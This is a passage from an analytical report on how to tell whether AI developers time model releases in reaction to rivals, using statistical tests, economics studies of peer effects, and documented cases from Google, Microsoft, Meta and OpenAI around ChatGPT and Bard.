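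If launch dates were random, 17% of launches would be followed by another within a week at the 2023 pace, and 58% at the 2026 pace. Launches that closely follow another would therefore have become more than three times as common even if no developer had reacted to another.

Measured release rates depend heavily on which models are counted. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that software compiled from public sources, lists 55 language models from ten developers in the first seven months of 2026. It also tracks the much smaller set of models that took the lead on one benchmark index. The average of the last five gaps between these leading models was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 by July 2026. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, which includes many small models, lists 59 releases in September 2026 alone.

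| Models counted | Average gap in 2026 | Chance of another launch within a week |
|---|---|---|
| New leaders on a benchmark index | 28 days | 22% |
| Flagships from seven developers | 8 days | 58% |
| Public language models from ten developers | 4 days | 84% |
| Nearly everything (September only) | Half a day | Almost 100% |

These percentages include launches by the same company. By Segreto's figures, there is a 47% chance that one of the other six developers would launch in the week after an Anthropic launch.

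Even lists with similar aims differ. Segreto found no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, but the research organization Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, with a capability score close to that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of date can also make a release look like a reaction to a rival when it wasn't. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set a new capability record, as released on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, which broke that record, as released on 16 April. Those dates make o3 look like a quick reply to Google, although OpenAI had announced it in December 2024.

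### What an excess over chance would look like

In April 2026, five of the seven developers in Segreto's count launched models within eight days of each other. Epoch AI dates the launches as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (April 16), xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta (April 17), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 20), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 23) and DeepSeek's V4 Pro (April 24). If launches came at random, every eight days on average, any particular run of five would have a 2% chance of falling within eight days. But Segreto counted 23 launches in 2026, which contain 19 overlapping runs of five, so the chance that at least one run would be this close together could be as high as 36%.

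A researcher should therefore count follow-ons across the whole calendar instead of picking out a striking week. If chance alone would put a rival's launch in the week after half of those 23 launches, we would expect 11 or 12 follow-ons, and about 17 would make chance an unlikely explanation. The threshold is probably a little higher, because one launch can follow several others, so the 23 cases aren't independent.

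A better test would compare the real calendar with shuffled ones. The researcher could shift each company's whole list of launch dates forwards or backwards by a random number of weeks, up to perhaps eight. This preserves the spacing of the company's launches, its preference for certain weekdays and its busy years. If the real calendar contains more follow-ons than nearly all of several thousand shuffled calendars, the launches are closer together than chance would explain.

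Another test is to compare the number of launches in the week after each leading model's release with the number in the week before it. The researcher has to pick the leaders by a rule that ignores the order of launches, such as counting only models that set a capability record. If every launch counts as a possible leader, the two totals are always equal. When Cedar launches three days after Ash, for example, Cedar's launch falls in the week after Ash's and Ash's falls in the week before Cedar's, so both totals rise by one.

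Developers may be reacting to each other even if follow-on launches are no more common than chance predicts. Some may rush to release after a rival's launch while others wait for a quieter week to avoid sharing press coverage, and the two reactions could cancel out. If instead 60 of 100 launches have a follow-on and chance predicts 50, about ten need another explanation, but the dates can't show which ten.

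### The reflection problem

If launches do bunch more than chance predicts, developers might be reacting to each other or to the same outside events. The economist Charles Manski analysed the difficulty of telling these explanations apart in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) and called it the reflection problem. His later lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) explains the name. Someone who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and a mirror image move almost together can't tell, however long they watch, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person or something else moves both.

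Manski uses an equation to separate the possible causes. In simplified notation, it is

*y* = α + β*Y* + γ*Z* + δ*w* + η*z* + *u*

Applied to AI, *y* could be how early a developer launches, and *Y* the average of this across its group. *z* is a characteristic of the developer, such as how much it spends on computing power, and *Z* is the group's average spending. *w* stands for circumstances that the whole group shares, such as the supply of new chips, and *u* for everything else. The Greek letters measure the strength of each effect:

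- β is the effect of the others' behaviour. A developer launches earlier because its rivals do.
- γ is the effect of the others' characteristics. A developer launches earlier because its rivals are rich, whenever they launch.
- δ is the effect of shared circumstances, which requires no reaction to anyone.

The trouble is that *Y* is itself a result of the other terms. Averaging the equation over the group, with *u* averaging to zero, gives

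*Y* = (α + (γ + η)*Z* + δ*w*) / (1 − β)

so the group's behaviour contains no information that isn't already in *Z* and *w*. Putting this back into the first equation gives

*y* = α/(1 − β) + ((γ + βη)/(1 − β))*Z* + (δ/(1 − β))*w* + η*z* + *u*

A researcher can estimate the four combinations of letters in this equation, but there are five letters to find.

For example, let α be 0 and η be 1. In one world, developers respond to each other's launches, with β at 0.5, γ at 0 and δ at 0.5. In another, they ignore each other's launches, with β at 0 and both γ and δ at 1. Both worlds produce the same equation, *y* = *Z* + *w* + *z* + *u*, so we couldn't tell them apart even with data on a million launches from each.

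This example assumes that the researcher can measure *w*, but outsiders can't measure everything that AI developers share, such as ideas that spread through private conversations. In his fuller version, Manski also divides shared causes into similar surroundings and similar unmeasured traits, and shows that data on behaviour can't tell those apart either.

The researcher also has to know which developers influence each other. Manski found that someone who doesn't already know which people influence each other can't work it out from their behaviour. It isn't obvious whether OpenAI considers only Anthropic when timing its launches, all the US developers, or the Chinese ones as well.

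Launches happen in order, unlike movements in a mirror. If Ash launches on Monday and Cedar on Thursday, Ash can't be responding to news of Cedar's launch, but it may have known Cedar's plans. A shared cause can also produce this order, for example if both developers are waiting for chips and Ash gets them first.

Later work has found ways around parts of the problem. Cohen-Cole (2004) shows that the effects of others' behaviour and others' characteristics can be separated if people respond to more than one group. *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences* (Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao, 2019) separates the effect of others' choices on whether someone considers an option from their effect on how attractive the option is. The method needs a long record of choices and a stable pattern of influence. When applying it to two Chinese tea chains, Kashaev and colleagues also assumed that a chain's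 stores in nearby markets affected whether it considered a new market, but not how profitable that market would be.

Each of these solutions replaces missing evidence with an assumption. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. AI developers have changed so quickly since 2023 that it would be a strong assumption that the pattern of influence among them has stayed stable.

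### Knowing that developers react does not show why

Suppose a researcher could run a perfect experiment. Before each of Ash's launches, a court tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, Ash must wait a month. Over several years, Cedar also launches later whenever Ash is delayed. Since the coin toss is unrelated to chips, conferences or anything else the companies share, Cedar must be reacting to Ash.

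The experiment still wouldn't show whether this is a release cascade, since learning, competitive pressure and marginal-risk reasoning could all produce the same dates.

In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) points out that many kinds of interaction can produce the same outcomes. One person's action can affect another's through constraints, expectations or preferences. Learning about safety works through expectations, while losing customers is closer to a constraint. To distinguish learning from competitive pressure, a researcher needs an event that affects only one of them, or a group of companies that only one of them can influence.

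### Soft drinks and auditors

Asaba and Lieberman used the second approach to study Japanese soft drink makers. They reasoned that a firm looking for information would follow the largest firms, which probably know the most, while a firm worried about competition would follow firms like itself. They looked at monthly data on 48 firms and at what each firm's rivals had launched in the previous six months.

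For ten brand-new products, their estimates imply that a recent launch by a smaller rival raised a given small firm's odds of entering in a given month by about 20%, while a launch by one of the five largest firms raised them by about 60%. Whether the earlier entrants were of similar size or came from the same original industry (such as brewing or dairy) made no clear difference. In established categories, launches by firms from the same industry did make a difference, and the largest firms had no special influence.

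This is decent evidence, but other explanations are possible. When a large firm such as Suntory launches a new kind of drink, its advertising may create demand for the whole category, so a small firm could profit by following without having learned anything from Suntory's judgement. Asaba and Lieberman acknowledge that firms from the same industry might also follow each other because they interpret information in similar ways. The test would be harder to apply to AI, where the companies with the most respected safety testing are also each other's closest competitors.

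Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, instead used the sudden collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001, which forced its clients to find new auditors. Jensen had earlier found that clients were more likely to leave Andersen when others had left, and interpreted this as imitation. Barnett and colleagues point out that the clients had little choice, because their auditor was going out of business. In the terms used for AI launches, Jensen may have mistaken a common shock, Andersen's collapse, for a reaction to other clients' departures.

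The collapse explained why the clients all moved at about the same time, so Barnett and colleagues looked at where 527 of them went among the four remaining big auditors. A client that imitated its rivals would choose their auditor, while one that worried about competition would avoid it, since an auditor sees sensitive information and might leak it.

They found no evidence of imitation. The odds that a client would choose an auditor were about 17% lower if that auditor already worked for one of the client's slightly smaller rivals. Larger rivals made no clear difference. In a second analysis, of 3,073 companies, the odds that a company would leave its auditor were 61% higher if a larger rival had just moved to that auditor from Andersen. Both results are fairly weak statistically, significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. The method may be more useful than the findings. When an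 outside event forces several AI developers to decide at the same time, the timing of their decisions is poor evidence of whether they imitate each other, but what they choose could still be useful evidence.

### What drug companies do when a rival fails

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) separates learning from competition more directly than either of these studies, by examining how drug companies respond when a rival's drug fails in clinical trials. If the two drugs work by the same biological mechanism, the failure suggests that the company's own drug may fail too, which is a reason to stop developing it. If they treat the same disease, the failure also leaves the company with one less competitor, which is a reason to continue. The company's response therefore shows which reason matters more.

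A rival's launch can make an AI developer less worried about safety and more worried about losing customers. Both changes give the developer a reason to release its own model.

Krieger followed 10,639 projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting each drug for each disease as a separate project. In an average quarter, companies stopped about 1.2% of them. The table shows how this rate changed in the six months or so after a rival's failure.

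| What the failed drug had in common with the project | Change in the rate at which companies stopped the project |
|---|---|
| Disease only | Down 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Mechanism only | Up 17% |
| Disease and mechanism | Up 109% |

Companies were about twice as likely to stop after a failure in the bottom row. If competition had mattered most, they would have been more likely to continue, because they had lost a direct competitor. Learning outweighed competition, and companies learned most from failures in the same disease, since a side effect that is unacceptable in one disease may be tolerable in another. When Krieger pooled all failures, the effect almost disappeared. A study of AI that pooled all rivals could miss an effect for the same reason.

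In 2018, for example, Incyte's cancer drug failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing that failure as part of the context. Bristol-Myers also closed three trials of its own version.

Drugs with the same mechanism might fail together because they share a flaw that each company discovers in its own trial. To check this, Krieger repeated the analysis with projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial and found similar results. Companies also didn't stop projects at unusual rates just before the rival's announcement, as they might have if they had heard the bad news some other way.

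Competition did matter in some markets. Where few other companies were working on a disease, the failure of a rival with a different mechanism made companies less likely to stop developing their own drugs. Companies with drugs in phase III showed no clear response to failures in phase II. They already had more evidence of their own, which fits the idea that a developer with good tests has less reason to rely on its rivals' results.

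Krieger estimated that learning from rivals accounted for 129 of the 2,550 terminations, or about 5%. This is good evidence that large companies with a lot of money at stake learn from each other, but it only partly supports the case for release cascades, because these companies learned from bad news and became more cautious, while a cascade requires them to learn from good news and become less cautious. A drug company also bears the loss when its own drug fails. Much of the harm from a misused AI model falls on other people, so the developer has less reason to care what its rivals' experience shows.

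### A similar comparison for AI

Krieger's method suggests sorting AI developers by what they share with the leader. Suppose Ash launches a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Cedar has an equally capable model but sells only to its own government, which would never buy from Ash. Birch sells a coding assistant to the same businesses as Ash, but the assistant is too weak to be much use to hackers.

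Cedar could learn something about the danger of its own model from Ash's launch, but it loses no customers to Ash. Birch could lose many customers to Ash, but it learns almost nothing about the safety of its own, much weaker model. Competitive pressure is therefore a poor explanation if only developers like Cedar speed up after launches like Ash's, and learning about safety is a poor explanation if only developers like Birch do. If a fourth company that shares neither risks nor customers with Ash speeds up too, all of them are probably responding to a shared cause other than Ash's launch.

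A reaction by Cedar might still reflect marginal-risk reasoning, but attacks and withdrawals can help distinguish such reasoning from learning. The table lists the predictions for a developer like Cedar.

| What happens to the rival's model | If the developer is learning about safety | If it is relying on marginal-risk reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The rival launches it | More willing to release | More willing to release |
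| Criminals use it in an attack, and it stays on sale | Less willing | More willing, or no change |
| The rival withdraws it after finding a danger | Less willing | Less willing |
| The rival withdraws it to save money | No change | Less willing |

The second and fourth rows are the informative ones. The last two assume that the rival never released the model's weights.

Withdrawals are less useful for measuring competition. If Ash withdraws its model, competitive pressure could lead Birch to wait, because it has less to lose by waiting, or to hurry, because it can win Ash's customers by launching before Ash returns. Neither response would therefore count against competitive pressure.

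### Why the comparison would be difficult

AI developers launch too few models for statistical comparisons to work well. Suppose researchers compare the weeks just after a relevant rival launch with other weeks, and have 20 launches in each group. A rival's launch would have to raise the launch rate by about 85% before they could rule out chance. To detect an increase of 17%, like the one Krieger found for drugs that shared only a mechanism, they would need about 300 launches in each group. At one launch every eight days, collecting all 600 would take 13 years. Withdrawals are even rarer, and Claude Fable 5's withdrawal in 2026 is one of the few prominent examples.

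It would also be hard to find enough developers like Cedar and Birch. Many drugs treat the same disease through different biological mechanisms, or different diseases through the same mechanism. General-purpose AI models, however, mostly share both their risks and their customers. Developers of downloadable models sometimes serve different customers, but Epoch AI found that the best of these models have been about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. A downloadable model launched a week after the leader's is therefore usually less capable and may not carry the same risks.

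Another problem with waiting four months for a comparable model is that, with a flagship launch every eight days, there will be about 15 launches in that time, and nobody could tell which of them the follower learned from. A short window after each launch avoids this, but it favours competitive pressure as the explanation, because learning is usually slower.

AI developers' secrecy hides many of the most useful cases. Drug companies have to register their trials publicly, and Krieger could see projects that never reached the market. But an AI developer can finish a model, become alarmed by a rival's accident and delay for three months without telling anyone. A list of release dates would show only an ordinary launch.

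Krieger's approach also assumed that the news was a surprise, that companies did not wait to see how their rivals fared, and that few outside events affected similar projects at once. These assumptions are reasonable for drug trials, since companies don't start trials they expect to fail, and waiting uses up the life of a patent. Krieger gives software as an example of a field where demand is less stable. In AI, a developer might well wait for a rival to go first.

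A developer might also release first because it knows what a rival is planning. If Cedar hears on Monday that Ash will launch on Thursday, it may bring its own launch forward to Tuesday. Cedar would be reacting to Ash, but the release dates would make Ash look like the follower.

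## What internal documents and stated reasons can show

If Cedar moved its launch to Tuesday because it had heard about Ash's plans, someone at Cedar probably wrote a message about the change on Monday. That message could reveal more about Cedar's reasons than years of release dates, because learning about safety and competitive pressure would leave different evidence in the company's files.

| Explanation | What the files should contain |
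|---|---|
| Learning about safety | A lower risk estimate after the rival's launch, with the rival's experience as the reason |
| Competitive pressure | Talk of lost customers, staff or influence, with the risk estimate unchanged |
| Marginal-risk reasoning | A comparison with the harm people can already do using the rival's model, with the risk estimate unchanged |
| Shared readiness | A launch date and a set of safeguards, both fixed before the rival moved |
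| Common shock | A change of plan that cites an outside event, at several companies at once |

The clearest sign of a release cascade would be managers overruling a warning from the developer's own tests because rivals' launches had reassured them. An overruled warning isn't enough by itself, because a company that fears losing customers will overrule warnings too.

### Which records are hardest to shape afterwards

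Once a company has launched a model, it has reasons to make the decision look good, so the best evidence is what it wrote before anyone asked for an explanation. This table ranks the main kinds of record, starting with the hardest to shape afterwards.

| Record | How easily someone can shape it afterwards | What may distort it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Dated risk estimates | Hard, because the number and date come before the outcome | Staff may want a number that permits the launch |
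| Minutes and launch approvals | Hard, because several people have copies | The note-taker may leave out objections, or reasons that would look bad in court |
| Private messages | Fairly hard, and the writers seldom expect strangers to read them | People exaggerate to persuade their colleagues |
| Sworn testimony | Easier, though lying is a crime and the other side may have documents | Witnesses forget, or have money at stake, and lawyers choose the questions |
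| Leaks | The leaker can't change the document but can choose which part to pass on | Leakers have often lost an argument inside the company |
| Launch posts | Easy, because the company writes them after deciding | The company wants customers and fears lawsuits |
| Later interviews | Very easy, because the speaker knows how things turned out | Hindsight makes lucky decisions look wise |

The order is rough. A complete leaked document would be as good as the original, but the public usually sees only a phrase or two.

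The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused the company's leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission, produced several kinds of evidence. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from November 2023, when OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman. He asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She probably wasn't writing with a jury in mind, whereas witnesses know that a jury will hear their testimony. One witness, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, acknowledged under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

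Documents can provide a check on testimony. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* reports on a later stage of the US government's antitrust case against Google, in which Google's lawyer made OpenAI's Nick Turley confirm he had written that ChatGPT had "what we need to win". That statement fit poorly with his argument that Google's data could help OpenAI.

A company can more easily say in public that it learned something than that it feared losing sales. Saying that it studied a rival's release and concluded its own was safe sounds responsible, while lawyers for anyone the model later hurt could use an admission that it was losing customers. So an admission of commercial fear deserves more weight than a claim to have learned. When Anthropic cited its rivals in February 2026, it wrote about losing influence over the field, which is easier to admit than losing revenue.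 The audience also matters, because investors like to hear that a company is competing hard.

### How much a memo is worth

Suppose Cedar releases its model after Ash, and we find a memo in which a Cedar executive points out that Ash's launch did no harm. If Cedar was learning about safety, the chance of such a memo might be 50%. If Cedar was worried about losing customers to Ash, the chance might still be 20%, because the executive would want a respectable justification. The memo is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, times as likely if Cedar was learning, so finding it multiplies the odds in favour of learning by 2.5.

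Someone who at first thinks competitive pressure is three times as likely as learning has odds of 1 to 3 for learning. The memo raises those odds to 2.5 to 3, so pressure is still the more likely explanation, at 55%. To make this person 90% sure of learning, the memo would have to be 27 times as likely under learning as under pressure.

How the memo was found also matters. Suppose ten executives each have the same chance of writing one, and Cedar searches its files for something to show a journalist. It would find at least one memo 99.9% of the time under learning and 89% of the time under pressure, so the memo would multiply the odds in favor of learning by only 1.1.

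Not seeing a memo is even weaker evidence. If one executive's memo has a 5% chance of becoming public, not seeing it reduces by 2% the odds that the release came from learning about safety rather than from competitive pressure.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence of competitive pressure. Sales departments routinely write worried memos about rivals, so even a large number of them doesn't show that competition decided the launch. If such a memo would exist 95% of the time when pressure drove the release and 80% of the time when learning did, finding one multiplies the odds of pressure by only about 1.2.

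### Honest people with the wrong reasons

The executive may also have written the memo in good faith and still be wrong about why he changed his mind. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, often by judging unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence.

Suppose a test gives an alarming result for a dangerous model 70% of the time. Cedar's staff accept a reassuring result immediately, but if the result is alarming, they suspect a fault, rerun the test and use the second result. A dangerous model would then pass 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the time, instead of 30%. Nobody has lied, and every step looks like good scientific practice. If Ash's launch made the staff keen to find faults in the test, then *p* fell because *L* had risen, and the real cause was competitive pressure.

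One check is whether the company also changes its mind about models it does not want to sell. If three quiet months with Ash's model are good evidence about models of that kind, Cedar should become less worried about all such models, including its rivals', and more worried again after a bad month. A risk estimate that only ever falls, and always just before a launch, is suspicious.

Two reasons that would each have been enough are even harder to separate when different people hold them. Suppose Cedar needs two votes out of three to launch, and its general counsel has been in favour all along. After Ash's launch, the head of safety changes her vote because nothing has gone wrong, and the head of sales changes his because customers are leaving. The vote is now unanimous, but Cedar would still have launched by two votes to one if only one of them had changed their vote.

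The head of safety and the head of sales may give different reasons for the same release, the first citing learning and the second competition, so a reporter who interviewed only one of them could quote accurately and still give an incomplete account. Separating the two motives would require minutes that gave each person's reasons, and preferably some record of what each would have done otherwise.

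### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is probably the best-documented case of a company changing its release decisions after a rival's launch. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had its own chatbots. It had announced one, Meena, in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which reprints a New York Times investigation from April 2023.

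In December 2022, Google staff asked at a company meeting whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes CNBC's report of the meeting. In the release rule, Dean's reply mostly concerns *H*, the harm the company counts.

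Google's leaders were changing course that same month. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided within nine days to prepare a set of AI products immediately because the company's business model might be at risk. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who reviewed the safety of new products. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended a meeting where Walker addressed the council. In a recording that the newspaper reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had called AI the company's priority and had said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

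In January 2023, The New York Times reported on a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI. The plans included a "Green Lane" for faster reviews. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". As a rival, he had an interest in that reading, but he was probably right. The reported plan was about how much risk to accept, which fits competitive pressure better than learning about safety, though this inference depends on one quoted word and a reporter's paraphrase.

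Google quickly answered ChatGPT with Bard. On 2 February, Microsoft invited a journalist from the trade site Search Engine Land to a 7 February event where it would present a Bing search engine with a chatbot. Google announced Bard on 6 February, with access only for "trusted testers". That month, a Google employee posted an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw the message, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

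In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. According to Communications Today's reprint, two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

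From outside, this looks rather like a release cascade. Google launched despite a warning from its own reviewers, when a rival's similar product already had an estimated 100 million monthly users. But the recorded reasons are mostly about business, and the timing also suggests a business motive. Nine days was long enough to learn that people wanted chatbots but far too short to learn whether they were safe. OpenAI's president said that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days.

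Competitive pressure is therefore the best explanation for Google's hurry. The main gap in the evidence is that there are no published estimates of Bard's risk from before and after ChatGPT's launch. After more than 80 interviews, the New York Times later concluded that the fears that had slowed the big technology companies no longer "mattered as much" once ChatGPT was out (quoted in New Savanna, 2023). Without those estimates, it is hard to tell whether the fears had shrunk or something else had become more important.

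### What Google's executives said later

In October 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified in the antitrust case that Google had held its technology back because releasing it was "not quite yet responsible", given concerns about factuality and toxicity. The Justice Department argued that Google had delayed to protect its search monopoly and stopped delaying when Microsoft entered the race. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, explain that the department needed to show harm to consumers, and proving deliberate delay was one way to do so. Each side had a strong legal interest in its own version. Alba and Nylen also note that Google was much less modest about its AI on earnings calls than in court.

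Raghavan may have been telling the truth about why Google waited, but that doesn't explain why it then released Bard. Bard still gave false answers, including one about the James Webb Space Telescope in an early demonstration. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value afterward. Google replied that further training, guardrails and disclaimers made Bard safer. If so, *p* did fall, but because of Google's own safeguards rather than anything it had learned from OpenAI.

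Elizabeth Reid, another Google vice president, testified that Bard wasn't rushed out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* mocked this, and the February dates make it hard to believe the announcement was unrelated to Microsoft's event. But Reid's quoted answer is narrower than a flat denial. She said "I don't think you can make that conclusion", arguing correctly that errors don't prove haste, and pointed out that Microsoft's announcement had errors too.

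Pichai gave a different account at a conference in October 2025, saying that ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* also quotes him saying that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that there had been "a lot of risk" in doing so earlier. Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Taken literally, his remark about timing means that ChatGPT hardly changed when Google released its chatbot, which would make this a case of shared readiness.

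That is hard to reconcile with the orders of December 2022, and Pichai was speaking when Google had largely caught up and could be relaxed about the past. His remark about the "window" is still informative, because he also said that Google's chatbot hadn't reached a level at which people "would have been okay with" the company releasing it. If ChatGPT made the public more forgiving of chatbots that make things up, it reduced the blame Google expected but did not necessarily make the company less worried about the harm.

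### Microsoft and Meta

The private message that best fits competitive pressure is an internal email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in March 2023. He said it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to launch a product becomes the long-term winner, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". In public, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the company's commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast".

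The email can't explain why Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, because Schillace sent it the month after the launch. It also isn't purely about competition, since someone who believes that a company can fix problems later also believes that the harm will be limited. Microsoft's plans were older than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's success may have hurried the work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had previewed OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, decided that the technology was ready and told every product team to adopt it.

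The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on 27 January that, according to one employee, Meta staff had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. This is evidence of what some staff wanted, but little evidence of what Meta's leaders decided.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

OpenAI moved first, but it too was watching other companies. A retrospective in The Verge, republished by TechYes (2024), describes a team that saw ChatGPT as a risky bet and disagreed about when to release it, with some people wanting to wait. It would have made sense to build the chatbot on GPT-4, a more capable model already in development. Meta had also just withdrawn its Galactica model, which had generated false research.

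A company learning about safety from its rivals should have become more cautious after Galactica. The team considered Galactica a concern but launched anyway. Either something else outweighed the lesson, or the team thought its own model was different enough that the lesson didn't apply.

Altman's posts on launch day called ChatGPT an "early demo" and "very much a research release". Willison (2025) pairs them with a later remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of it. Launch posts are normally weak evidence, since a company has good reason to lower expectations for a product that makes mistakes. Better evidence comes from an article in The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), which reports that OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. People who bet have a reason to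 be honest, so OpenAI's staff probably did expect a modest launch.

That makes it less likely that OpenAI was chasing an enormous new market, but it doesn't rule out rivalry. The Atlantic also reported that after rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders wanted to release one within weeks. If that is right, the launch resembles Cedar's move to Tuesday, because OpenAI was reacting to a launch that hadn't happened yet and can't have been reassured by how it went.

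OpenAI may have no formal record of how it weighed the risk of launching ChatGPT. Tasha McCauley, a board member at the time, testified in Musk's lawsuit, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. The Atlantic's article reports that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. If no record turns up, that is weak evidence of concealment, because it may never have been written.

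### What the trials left out

Also in Musk's lawsuit, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

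A company that skips a review may be hurrying because it fears a rival, or it may think the model is harmless. Campbell said that the model in India didn't present a huge risk and that she was worried about the precedent. Neither witness gave a rival's launch as the reason.

The court had little reason to ask about the timing of OpenAI's releases, because the legal question was whether the company had broken a charitable trust. The Mendocino Voice reports that the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", and barred an expert witness from discussing catastrophic risk. Many of the arguments were about OpenAI's early years, and one exhibit was a June 2015 email in which Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The jury's verdict for OpenAI in May 2026 therefore did not settle why the company launched its models when it did.

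The evidence from the Google case is biased in a different way, because antitrust lawyers look for documents about market share. MLex reports internal documents from the later hearings in which Google worried that AI apps would take some of its search business. If Google's files also contain a careful estimate of Bard's risk, neither side had much reason to show it to the judge. Court exhibits probably make competition look more important than a random sample of the same company's files would.

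### A risk estimate from before and after

The most useful record would be risk estimates that the developer logged before and after a rival's release, with the reason for any change. Suppose Cedar logs *p* at 0.02 on 1 April, and Ash launches on 2 April. On 5 April, Cedar lowers its estimate to 0.008, citing Ash's launch, and on 6 April it releases its own model without the filter it had planned.

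This would be better evidence of learning than anything now public about Google or OpenAI, and an outsider could use the numbers to check whether the change made sense. Let *p* be the chance that models of this kind are dangerous, and suppose again that Ash's tests are right 70% of the time. If Ash always obeyed its tests, Cedar could justifiably lower *p* from 0.02 to about 0.009 after Ash's launch. If Ash had an 80% chance of launching regardless of its test results, *p* should fall only to about 0.018. Three days without an incident would add almost no evidence of safety. In the second case, if Cedar lowered its estimate to 0.008, it would have treated Ash's launch as much stronger evidence than it was, or have been looking for an excuse.

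An unchanged estimate would be just as useful. If Cedar still put *p* at 0.02 on 5 April and launched the next day, it can't have been reassured about the danger. It might have cited other reasons in its note beside the number, such as two contracts it was about to lose or the harm people could already do with Ash's model.

Cedar should also write down what it would have done if its estimate had stayed the same. Otherwise, it might sincerely lower *p* when the head of sales had already made the launch certain. Because a company can edit its own files, Cedar would need to send each entry to an outsider, such as an auditor, on the day it was written.

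## What changes in safeguards can show

Developers don't publish dated logs like Cedar's, but outsiders can see some of the changes they make to their safeguards. A developer that has changed its mind about a danger can be expected to change the safeguards against that danger, while one that is only in a hurry can be expected to cut whatever takes longest.

| Explanation | What should happen after a rival's launch | What should happen later |
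|---|---|---|
| Learning about safety | The developer lowers its estimate of one risk and requires less protection against it | Protection stays lower even if competition eases |
| Competitive pressure | The developer shortens tests or accepts known gaps, with its stated risk unchanged | Testing recovers when competition eases |
| Marginal-risk reasoning | The developer compares its model or safeguards with a rival's | Protection returns if the rival withdraws its model or protects it better |
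| Shared readiness | Nothing changes because of the rival's date | Safeguards follow the developer's own models |
| Common shock | Several developers change their safeguards at about the same time | They may reverse the change together |

The ten-week filter shows why the last column matters. Cedar might drop the filter after Ash's launch because it has learned that the risk is 70% lower than it thought, because 70% of the harm would now happen anyway, or because it now loses four times as much by waiting. If competition then eases and the loss from waiting returns to its earlier level, Cedar would go back to building the filter only in the third case.

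Competition at the frontier has not eased since 2025, so nobody has been able to run that test. A substitute is to watch what the developer does after launch. Once Cedar's model is on sale, finishing the filter no longer delays the release. A developer that launched under pressure but still believes the danger is real should add the filter a few weeks late, while one that has learned the danger is small has much less reason to add it.

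### Testing time at OpenAI

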